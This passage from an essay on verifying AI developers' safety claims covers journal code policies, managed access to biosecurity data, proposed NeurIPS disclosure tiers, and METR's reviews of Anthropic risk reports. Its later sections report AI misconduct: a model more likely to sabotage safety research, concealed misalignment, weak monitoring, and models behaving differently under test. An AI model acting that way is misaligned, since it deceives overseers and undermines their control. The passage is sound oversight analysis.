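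According to Google Research's *Med-PaLM*, the company later built a second version and used it in MedLM, a family of models offered to its cloud customers. Google therefore had a commercial reason to keep the weights as well as a safety reason, but the code statement mentions only safety. The safety explanation is still consistent with selling access, since Google can monitor customers in ways it can't monitor people who download a model.

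### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, its spin-off for drug discovery, described it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024.

The team disclosed a good deal about the evaluation. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* describes a main test on 8,856 structures released in a public database between May 2022 and January 2023. The model trained only on structures released by September 2021, so it could not have memorised the answers. But some of the test structures resembled older ones, and the team reported certain results separately for those that didn't. All the training data came from public sources. The supplement described the algorithm in pseudocode, an outline that a computer can't run. It also included the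 model's predictions for PoseBusters, a benchmark of how small molecules bind to proteins, so anyone could score those predictions again.

The authors released neither the code nor the weights. Other scientists could use the model only on a website, for non-commercial purposes, with a limit of ten predictions a day. At that rate, one person would need almost two and a half years to repeat the main test, though a reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report pointed out that a dozen students with accounts could get through thousands of structures a month. A more serious restriction was that the website accepted only certain small molecules. This meant they could not test the model on new drug-like compounds, and critics regarded its ability to handle such compounds as one of the paper's central claims.

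The critics wrote to *Nature* within a week. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* reports that more than 1,000 scientists signed the letter. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, who helped write it, had refereed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code during the review without getting it. The critics argued that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and that restricted access to the original would then make the copy hard to validate. They also accused journals of applying their code policies unequally.

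Skipper replied that *Nature* considers biosecurity and ethical challenges when it decides on access to code, and that in such cases it works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode, which the referees see. Biosecurity is a reasonable concern, because better drug-design tools could conceivably help someone design a toxin, but it doesn't seem to have been DeepMind's main reason for limiting access. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which quotes a *Nature* news report, says the company initially defended the website as the right balance between research access and its commercial interests.

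Another Retraction Watch reader made a better case for the exception, arguing that science gains more if companies publish advances with restrictions than if they keep them secret. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* has a reasonable answer, which is that DeepMind could have posted a preprint, or just a blog post, and waited to submit to a journal until it was ready to release everything needed to reproduce the results. The public would have learned about the advance at the same time, without *Nature* certifying results that its referee could not test.

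DeepMind soon promised to release the code within half a year, and did so on 11 November 2024. Goddard (2024) told users of a molecular graphics program, in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, that the licence allowed only non-commercial use. To get the weights, users had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval, and at that point only scientists with an academic affiliation could get them. A drug company therefore still couldn't run the model itself to verify the claims about drugs. In *Addendum*, a short note that *Nature* attached to the paper later that month, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) specify that the release consisted of inference code, which runs the trained model but does not train a new one.

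Callaway (2024), in *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?*, reported in June that researchers were already aiming to train their own fully accessible versions of AlphaFold3. The pseudocode and public training data made this at least feasible, which it was not for the breast-screening model.

In this episode, peer review was a poor way of getting a company to release code. A referee asked for the code privately and got nothing, but within weeks of a public protest, DeepMind promised to release it. It is also odd that six months were enough to overcome the biosecurity objection if it was decisive, although DeepMind seems to have remained somewhat cautious, since it used an approval form for the weights.

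### SynthID-Text

By contrast, Google DeepMind released the code for its next *Nature* paper on a language model when the paper came out in October 2024, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). In that paper, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) presented SynthID-Text, which hides a statistical pattern in the text a model writes so that Google can recognise it later.

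A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. SynthID-Text changes only how the token is drawn. It combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to make a seed, which determines several scoring functions. Each function gives every possible token a 0 or a 1, effectively at random. In the paper's simplest example, the system draws eight candidates from the model's usual probabilities and pairs them off. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score on the first function wins, with ties broken by chance. The four winners compete on the second function and the remaining two on the third, and the overall winner becomes the next token.

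Suppose the two candidates in a pair are different tokens. At least one of them will score 1 three times out of four, so the winner scores 1 with probability 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a token drawn in the ordinary way. If both candidates are the same token, the contest makes no difference. The watermark is therefore weak when the model is almost certain what comes next, for instance when it states a well-known fact. To detect the watermark, someone with the key computes the average score of the text:

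$$\text{Score}(x)=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t,r_t)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *m* is the number of rounds, and $g_\ell(x_t,r_t)$ is the score of token $x_t$ in round $\ell$, given the seed $r_t$. Ordinary text averages about 0.5 and watermarked text somewhat more, so a long text is easier to classify than a short one. The team generally used 30 rounds and, in most experiments, a more elaborate score that gives better results.

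Google also had to show that the watermark doesn't make answers worse. It randomly sent some real Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermark, but neither was statistically significant.

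No outsider can re-examine this test, and even simple questions about it are hard to answer from the paper. The main text does not give the number of responses that users rated. The margin of error on the difference would be about 0.04 percentage points if they had rated all 20 million, but about 0.4 points if they had rated one in a hundred. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates are shares of the same total, so a gain in one should equal the loss in the other, yet the reported differences are 0.01% and 0.02%. Rounding could explain this, or the figures may be relative changes. These gaps don't undermine the conclusion that users hardly noticed the watermark, but Google could have settled the questions by publishing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts for each model, four numbers in all, without revealing anything about any user.

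The team did more than DeepMind had done for AlphaFold 3 by running a second test that others could check. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers that Gemma, Google's open-weight model, gave to 3,000 questions. They found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Google published these answers and ratings. It also measured detection on Gemma and on another company's open model, Mistral, so outsiders can rerun those experiments and try to remove the watermark. The team concedes that having another model paraphrase the text weakens the watermark. The paper does not seem to have provoked a protest like the one over AlphaFold 3, probably because outsiders could check these experiments.

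This is a good example for developers who want to publish evidence about a safeguard on a closed product. The open test lets critics find weaknesses in the method without access to Gemini. It doesn't prove that the watermark works equally well on Gemini, and there is some reason to doubt that it does, since the authors note that more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token.

### Changes since the disputes

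*Nature* does not seem to have tightened its basic rule since it published the AlphaFold 3 paper. Springer Nature announced a code policy for all its journals in February 2024, less than three months before the paper appeared, but according to UKSG (2024), nothing was to change at journals that already had a policy. The requirement to submit code for peer review is probably not new either, because the protest letter already accused journals of failing to enforce their policies on giving code to reviewers.

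Since September 2024, authors submitting to any *Nature*-branded journal have been able to share code and data through a platform called Code Ocean, according to UKSG's *Code Ocean and Springer Nature expand partnership across the Nature Portfolio* (2024). The platform packages code with the software it depends on, which would solve part of the problem the breast-screening team described, but authors don't have to use it.

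*Nature* automatically publishes referees' reports for papers submitted since June 2025, and this may have more effect. AlphaFold 3's supplementary files do not include a peer review file, and the public learned of Dunbrack's requests because he helped write the letter. Under the new policy, if a referee asked for code and the editor published the paper without it, readers could see the request and the authors' answer.

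*Science* still requires authors to share data and code, and it has begun to check whether they comply. Phelan (2026) reports in *First Editorial of 2026* that the journal spent the previous year working with DataSeer, an outside partner, to evaluate how well its papers follow the rule. All four Google papers went to *Nature*, so they don't show how *Science* would treat a developer that asked for an exception.

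### What a safety claim needs

The table shows what outsiders could do with each of the four papers when it came out, and what changed later:

| Paper | Check the reasoning | Rerun the test on the same model | Rebuild it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Very little | No | No |
| Med-PaLM | Partly; questions public, ratings not | No | No |
| AlphaFold 3 | Yes for one benchmark | Partly; academics fully from November 2024 | With months of work |
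| SynthID-Text | Yes for the Gemma study, no for Gemini | Yes on open models, no on Gemini | Yes; code public |

A safety claim needs the first two abilities but usually not the third, rebuilding the model, because the claim concerns a particular model that people are using and a rebuilt model is a different one. Volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, from its published description, and readers of Retraction Watch's report disagreed about the result. One thought the rebuilt version was clearly weaker than the original, and another thought it had since become stronger. Either way, nobody can learn how good AlphaZero was by playing against the copy. A rebuilt language model that refuses 94% of harmful requests would be similarly poor evidence about the developer's own model. Rebuilding a frontier model would also be very expensive and would create a second model with whatever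 dangers the first one has.

Claims about methods are the exception. If a developer reported that removing virology papers from the training data leaves a model unable to help with biological weapons, other researchers would have to train models with and without those papers to test the claim. They could do this with small models, much as Google tested its watermark on Gemma.

Outsiders would need the model's answers and the judge's verdicts to check the reasoning behind the 94% on HarmBench, whose prompts are already public. If the developer ran the full set of 400 text prompts, the judge counted 376 answers as refusals and 24 as harmful. The developer could keep the 24 private and publish the rest, so that outsiders could look for harmful answers that the judge had mistaken for refusals. If the developer worried about what they might find, it could use managed access, which limits sensitive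 material to vetted people. A journal could require this sharing under its existing data rules, and the critics of the breast-screening paper asked for essentially the same.

Under the present rules, it is harder to ensure that outsiders can rerun the test, because a developer can publish all its evaluation code without giving them access to the model. A journal that took safety claims seriously would require the developer to keep the tested version available for a fixed period, at least to referees and independent researchers, and to let them test it with and without its external filter. None of the published policies requires this.

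No equivalent rules apply to system cards, which don't even have to include a code or data availability statement. AlphaFold 3 was criticized, but it came with pseudocode, a list of its training data and the model's raw predictions on one benchmark, which is more than a developer normally provides with a system card. However, a system card usually accompanies a model that people can use, whereas readers of the Med-PaLM paper could not query the model. Any customer can run the HarmBench prompts on release day and count the refusals, although the service may include a filter that affects the count.

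## Reviewing evidence that is too dangerous or too secret to publish

The HarmBench prompts are public, so a developer reveals little by publishing its results on them. But a good test for biological weapons risk covers the steps that attackers would find hardest. Correct answers explain how to do those steps, and the testing protocol may show how to get past the model's refusals. Publishing all of this would let outsiders check a claim that the model is safe, but it could also help someone build a weapon.

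Developers also have trade secrets to protect. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that testers who can see the probabilities a model gives each possible next word may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. Testers who work for several companies could also carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks as other industries do, with non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and reading rooms on company premises.

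Vishwarupe and colleagues call the result an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, researchers expect more openness as a claim becomes more important, but in frontier safety the most important claims often come with the least evidence. One of their examples is a statement that outside testers found a model's help with weapons did not exceed a danger threshold. Developers almost never publish the protocol behind such a statement or the reason for the threshold.

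Developers used to be able to avoid part of this problem by using harmless tests. If a model did worse than human experts on questions about ordinary laboratory work, it probably couldn't guide anyone through making a weapon. That argument no longer works for the best models. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they beat every expert human score on its fixed-question tests. To argue that a model like this is safe, a developer needs more realistic tests or evidence that the model's safeguards work, and both are more sensitive.

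### The managed-access arrangement at Science

In October 2025, *Science* published a Microsoft-led paper about a weakness in the software that companies use to screen DNA orders. The first submitted version left out sensitive details. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, says the journal rejected that version as too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, gave a milder account in a Microsoft podcast, saying that the referees asked for some of the withheld details.

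Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, controls access to the sensitive data and code. The authors sorted this material into tiers by how much harm it could do. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts judges the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

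Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said on the podcast that most requests should succeed. Applicants without a recognisable institution can explain why they don't have one, and anyone IBBIS turns down gets a list of reasons and can dispute them. Without these options, a committee that relies on familiar names could easily shut out good scientists at obscure or poorly funded institutions. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, makes balancing security against equitable access one of its two main principles.

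*Science* agreed to publish the paper with part of its evidence available only through IBBIS. The journal's data rules already allowed exceptions for security, but this one named an organization to control access and included a procedure for requesting it. Microsoft believes that no leading journal had formally endorsed such a system before. A second journal has since published a paper that uses it. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) withhold their supplementary data as a potential information hazard and direct requests to IBBIS.

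Peer review made this paper more open. The authors had posted a preprint in December 2024, and Alexanian said that a lot of information was restored before publication. Consulting experts before the preprint had had the opposite effect. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that worked on the study, described that process at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). He said the most cautious reviewers tended to have outsized influence, because authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Journal referees have a very good reason to ask for more detail when they can't follow the evidence, while security experts have little reason to ask for it.

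The arrangement also took a long time to work out. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft said on the podcast that the major screening providers fixed the weakness within a week or two and that the team wrote the paper within a month. The team then spent between a year and a half and two years deciding what to publish and how. Other teams should need less time because they can copy the arrangement, but even a quarter of that delay would be awkward for a developer about to release a model.

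The arrangement would need other changes to work for a frontier model. IBBIS controls a fixed set of files, but checking a claim about a model usually requires the model itself, often with its refusals turned off, and no developer is likely to hand that to a nonprofit. IBBIS also serves readers after publication, while people deciding whether to trust a release need somebody to have looked at the evidence beforehand. Microsoft also had less to fear from a hostile reader than a developer would, because it was not defending the safety of its own product.

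### The three tiers

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the confidential check at NeurIPS take place before publication. Authors would submit an inventory of safety claims with their paper and request one of three disclosure tiers for each claim. They would also provide a scope statement giving the model version, test environment, safeguards and remaining uncertainties.

The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. They would also cover any paper that reports testing a model for autonomous hacking, self-replication, strategic deception or help with weapons of mass destruction, even if the model is small and the result is reassuring.

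| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the authors may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for redactions | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Nothing about thresholds or release; the claim is background only |

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. In the public tier, it would have to release its prompts, code and scoring rules, or a harmless substitute for the dangerous parts. It could substitute questions about routine laboratory problems, but a leading model would probably outscore experts on them. That wouldn't prove the model dangerous, since making a weapon takes much more than knowing how to fix a failed experiment, but the developer could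 no longer make its simplest argument, that the model isn't capable enough to help. It could still report that the model refuses 94% of a public set of dangerous requests, a narrower claim about the model's willingness to help rather than its ability.

For the controlled tier, Vishwarupe and colleagues invent a paper on a model, Frontier-7B. Its authors claim that the model stays below a threshold for "medium uplift", meaning moderate help to an attacker, on 2,400 private prompts. They tested a near-release version with its refusals loosened and its other safeguards off, which is the right choice for measuring ability. The panel receives every prompt and score, the automatic judge's instructions, the reasons for the threshold, access to the tested version and some records of the model's internal activity. Readers get a short public statement in which the panel finds the claim adequately supported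 within its scope and adds three caveats. The authors did not test the model as an agent or check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. The automatic judge also disagreed with the majority of human judges on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts, and the authors did not account for this when comparing the result with the threshold.

The last caveat is more serious than the invented panel makes it sound. The example doesn't give the rate of dangerous answers, so suppose the judge flagged 3% of them, or 72. If the human majority is right and the sample is representative, the judge was wrong about 192 of the 2,400 answers. Let *f* be the number of harmless answers it flagged by mistake. It must then have missed 192 − *f* dangerous ones, so the true number of dangerous answers is

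$$72 - f + (192 - f) = 264 - 2f$$

Since *f* can't be more than 72, between 120 and 264 answers were actually dangerous, or 5% to 11%. The measured 3% would be too low even at the bottom of that range. The corrected figure may or may not put the model over the threshold, but a real panel should ask for it before signing anything. It should also ask how scores on prompts translate into help for an actual person.

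A developer's best evidence may be a realistic trial in which novices attempted parts of the process with the model's help, but the developer won't show the protocol to anyone. In the restricted tier, the paper could mention the trial as background but couldn't use it to conclude that the model gives no meaningful help. If the paper's main result depended on the trial, the paper wouldn't qualify as an empirical safety paper. Oddly, the most realistic test could then support the weakest claim. The rule is still right, because readers can't tell a good secret trial from a bad one. It would also give developers a reason to let somebody they trust review the protocol, and government AI safety institutes are obvious candidates.

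### Badges and a reporting standard

Vishwarupe and colleagues took the idea of graded labels from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists that gives papers badges for the code and data behind them. They say ACM distinguishes between available material, material that reviewers have examined, and validated results, and that authors can show reviewers proprietary material without releasing it.

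The three tiers in the NeurIPS proposal limit what a paper's authors may conclude, whereas an ACM badge only shows how far others can check the paper. But ACM distinguishes better between releasing evidence and confirming it. Under the NeurIPS proposal, a paper could be labeled "Publicly Reproducible" because its authors had released everything needed to rerun the test, even if nobody had rerun it. A separate label for results that someone else had also obtained would fix this.

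*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for what developers should report about their tests of chemical and biological capabilities, written with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, companies and civil society. Its first version covers only benchmarks, not trials with human participants. Its 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, include reporting the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, an example question with an answer, a human score for comparison, and the result that would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

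Under STREAM, developers can leave out hazardous details without losing points if they show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include its statement in the report. This is close to the controlled tier, except that a NeurIPS panel would also judge whether the evidence supports the claim. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a useless test perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use the grade as a measure of whether a model is safe.

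Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and newer ones have since replaced them. All three cards missed the same seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or a specific result that would have changed the developer's mind.

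Two other omissions made the models look less capable than they were. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three, though on one of the six the experts had taken a harder version, which favors the model. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using a format with one correct choice per question. The test's designers recommend a harder format that asks for all the correct choices, and in that format o3 outscored o1 by 44% to 35%.

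Publishing the experts' scores or the effect of the format would not have helped an attacker. Much of what is missing from system cards is safe to publish, and developers could add it without a confidential panel or any new institution.

### Who would check the evidence, and who would pay

The NeurIPS panel would have five to seven members serving three-year terms. They could be academics with no funding from a frontier developer in the past two years, staff of government institutes, or researchers from testing organisations such as METR that don't get most of their money from a single developer. Members would have to step aside if they had written a paper with the submitting authors in the past five years. These rules are sensible, but the field is so small that they would exclude many of the people best able to find a mistake. Vishwarupe and colleagues would reduce this problem slightly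 by letting industry researchers advise without a vote.

The plan for anonymity is less convincing. The institution hosting the evidence would know the authors' names but withhold them from the panel to keep review double-blind. Anyone who can use a frontier model could probably tell within minutes which company made it. Panel members would also sign their public statement by role instead of by name. Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely mostly on the reputation of the people vouching for it, so it would be better to name both the authors and the panel members.

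Researchers can also use secrecy as an excuse not to share their work. Baker and Church wrote in *Protein design meets biosecurity* (*Science*, 2024) that funders, publishers and policymakers should discourage scientists from citing biosecurity as a reason to withhold new methods. Baker does take the danger seriously, since The Tech reports that he took part in the early work that led to the Microsoft paper. Under the NeurIPS proposal, the panel could move supposedly sensitive material to the public tier, and the conference could reject a paper if its authors had requested the controlled tier in bad faith.

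Developers would still have a strong incentive to ask for confidentiality, because the controlled tier supports nearly the same conclusions as the public one, but at most seven people, rather than the whole field, look for mistakes. Vishwarupe and colleagues also allow proprietary but harmless testing material into the controlled tier, with only one reviewer. A developer could therefore hide an ordinary test for commercial reasons and still make a strong claim. The panel wouldn't exist in the first year, so ordinary reviewers would have to decide whether to trust a developer's request for secrecy without examining the material it covers.

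Alexanian described a better test for these requests. When preparing the *Science* paper, the researchers asked what someone could do with each piece of information, and whether publishing it would change the risk at all compared with what was already available. She said this allowed them to publish more. A developer that had to answer the same questions about each item might be able to justify withholding its prompts, but would struggle to explain how its sample size or error rate could help anyone make a weapon.

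The pilot looks manageable at first. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit it to five papers a year and estimate that each would take 40 to 60 hours of panel time, or about 6 to 12 hours per member. That is enough time to read the evidence carefully but not to repeat a difficult test. Charnock and colleagues cite the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which two outside groups had less than a week, as an example of testers getting too little time. Partner institutions would provide the secure computers and would pay the panel if they could, with the NeurIPS Foundation as a fallback.

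Managed access costs more when it has to last. Jaime Yassif of NTI told the National Academies workshop that it would take a lot of money, which independent academics and small startups don't have, and that governments would need to help. Frontier developers can afford it, but a reviewer who depends on a developer for next year's budget has a reason to be lenient. Microsoft handled this fairly well by giving IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. Because the money came up front, IBBIS doesn't have to please Microsoft to keep the programme going.

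### Whether developers would stay away

Vishwarupe and colleagues expect developers to accept the rules because peer review gives claims a legitimacy that a company's own website can't. They add that a developer's inability to meet even the controlled tier's terms is informative about its claim. The second point is fair, but the first is doubtful for the most important claims, which developers make in system cards and which governments and customers use without waiting for conference review. Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the National Academies workshop that many people who build biological AI tools don't care about publications and have "completely sidestepped this entire process".

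A developer could also gain the prestige of peer review without accepting limits on its safety claims. It could submit its testing method and scores to NeurIPS, leave out any conclusion about safety, and then cite the peer-reviewed paper in its system card to support a claim that the model is below the danger threshold. The referees would see that the paper reported a weapons test, but they would have no safety claim to restrict, and the conference has no authority over the system card. STREAM applies to the card itself, so it would at least expose missing evidence there if someone graded the card and published the result.

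## Outside reviews of system cards, risk reports and safety cases

Outsiders review some system cards, although no editor has to approve them. Most of these reviewers read only the public documents. A few, mainly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, work with the developer and see private material. These few often know far more than a journal referee would, but the developer has usually chosen them and had some control over what they could publish.

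### Treating the GPT-4 report as a manuscript

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it posted a technical report with a system card on arXiv. Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues (2024) reviewed the file in *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card*. The model is long obsolete, but the review is a good test of how much people can learn from the documents alone. The group downloaded the file on 22 March 2023 and added line numbers, as a journal would. Twelve of them, from six countries, reviewed it, with backgrounds in AI, language processing, public health, law, policy, social science, healthcare research and bioethics. Each worked alone from a list of criteria based on earlier guidance for referees, and could also comment on anything else. The group then sorted all the comments into categories.

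The reviewers praised OpenAI for the time and money it spent on the report, and for a system card that described risks and remedies at length. They mainly complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its training data or the people whose ratings shaped the model's behaviour, so nobody could tell what biases GPT-4 had picked up. They also wanted to know how confident the model was in each answer, particularly for medical use. They pointed out that multiple-choice exams are a poor guide to how well a model writes short answers, which is what most people want from it. OpenAI had published summary statistics and some examples, but no full set of prompts and responses. The reviewers also mentioned that the source files of early drafts show that OpenAI cut back its material on toxic content, which a journal referee would not normally see.

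These are sensible criticisms, and *Nature*'s referees made a similar one about DeepSeek's training data. But the reviewers of OpenAI's system card couldn't establish whether any of its safety results were right. They acknowledge that they had limited access to the model and relied mostly on OpenAI's own materials. Most of their expertise was in medicine. The system card covers tests for weapons and cyberattack risks, but none of the seven points in the review's summary is about the quality of those tests.

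OpenAI had no obligation to reply to the review, which appeared in *PLOS Digital Health* in January 2024, ten months after GPT-4's release. Unlike the system card, the review had gone through a journal's editorial process.

### Simula's analysis of a Claude system card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, covers two models that Anthropic launched in June 2026. Michael Riegler and five colleagues compared the models' system card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not set out to test the models, and could not have done so at the time because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with an emergency US export control order.

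The reviewers found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some of these depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, others on private scoring methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. The other companies' cards had the same problem.

Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic's system card put unfavorable results under a reassuring headline. The card reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It also showed that Mythos 5 was worse at resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions slipped into a model's input) and at handling the risk of self-harm. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

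A good referee would have asked for these results to go in the summary, and should also have asked how common the behaviour was. Simula's own summary gives only the ratio, which would be sevenfold for a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

The team also compared cards over time and found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about test material in its training data, although it still disclosed more on this subject than OpenAI or Google. Anthropic had also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. This hinders outside testing, because anyone who triggers the safeguard will unknowingly measure a weakened model.

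METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't find an upper limit to its abilities. The tests didn't settle whether the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR had to rely on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic to conclude that it probably couldn't.

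### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more systematic than either review. Its researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency, giving one point for each indicator it satisfies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers revised the indicators between editions, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

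Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, the 2024 entry for GPT-4, shows how the scoring works. OpenAI got a point for explaining how it curated its data, because one section of the system card had enough information. It got no point for data augmentation, which means adding to the training data, for example by generating synthetic text. In the technical report, OpenAI had declined to describe how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Each score comes with a reference and a reason, so a company or a reader can dispute it. The researchers also record whether a disclosure is new, since a company can earn a point by publishing information during the exercise.

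This gives companies a definite reason to respond, which the GPT-4 reviewers could not offer. But like STREAM, the index measures only disclosure. GPT-4 earned a point because OpenAI disclosed whether it had filtered harmful material out of the training data, and would have earned it even if the filter had worked badly.

### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

Reviewers usually need evidence that the developer won't publish to judge whether a safety claim is true. Anthropic has let METR see some of this evidence since 2025. In its risk reports, Anthropic argues how much risk its models pose, and it gives METR fuller versions than the public gets.

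In the first, a pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material with METR, which agreed with the company's conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

The next review, in March 2026, was closer to journal peer review. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed a revised version it received on 3 March. It published both reviews and expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public report. METR also saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

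In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field, citing a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought that the survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and that it was little evidence either way. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", which would hardly matter in a large survey but here added to the impression of carelessness. More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely.

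METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed with Anthropic anyway, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. A journal editor could have held the paper back until the authors supplied that evidence. METR could only publish its opinion that the report was inadequate, months after customers had started using the model.

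### The misalignment review of October 2026

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026 and was 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

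Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the rating with eight claims, most of which fall under three arguments. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good enough at acting covertly to do great damage, that its training and testing make severe hidden misalignment unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. In the same section, Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the risk assessment.

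METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor edits in response to Anthropic's comments but changed no conclusions.

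Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

The last admission matters a great deal for how much comfort to take from the verdict. Let *L* mean that the risk really is low and *H* that it is high. A verdict of "low" changes the odds as follows:

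$$\frac{P(L\mid\text{“low”})}{P(H\mid\text{“low”})}=\frac{P(L)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(\text{“low”}\mid L)}{P(\text{“low”}\mid H)}$$

Suppose that before a review there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that reviewers rate a low risk as "low" 95% of the time. If they mistakenly rate a high risk as "low" only 5% of the time, a "low" rating reduces the chance of high risk to about 0.6%. If they make that mistake 60% of the time, it reduces the chance only to about 6.6%. These numbers are invented, but METR's description of its methods suggests that the second case is nearer the truth.

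METR's reason for agreeing will also stop applying as models become more capable. Anthropic will soon have to rely instead on arguments about its training and safeguards, which METR found weaker.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful academic working from the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring and could not have known it. METR told readers that the examples had lowered its opinion of the monitoring, without revealing them. This information is very useful, and reviewers like Gallifant's or Simula's can't provide it.

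### More access and more redactions

Anthropic changed the terms in October 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's and would publish its results. The Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six people received this access, along with company hardware and a place to work. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

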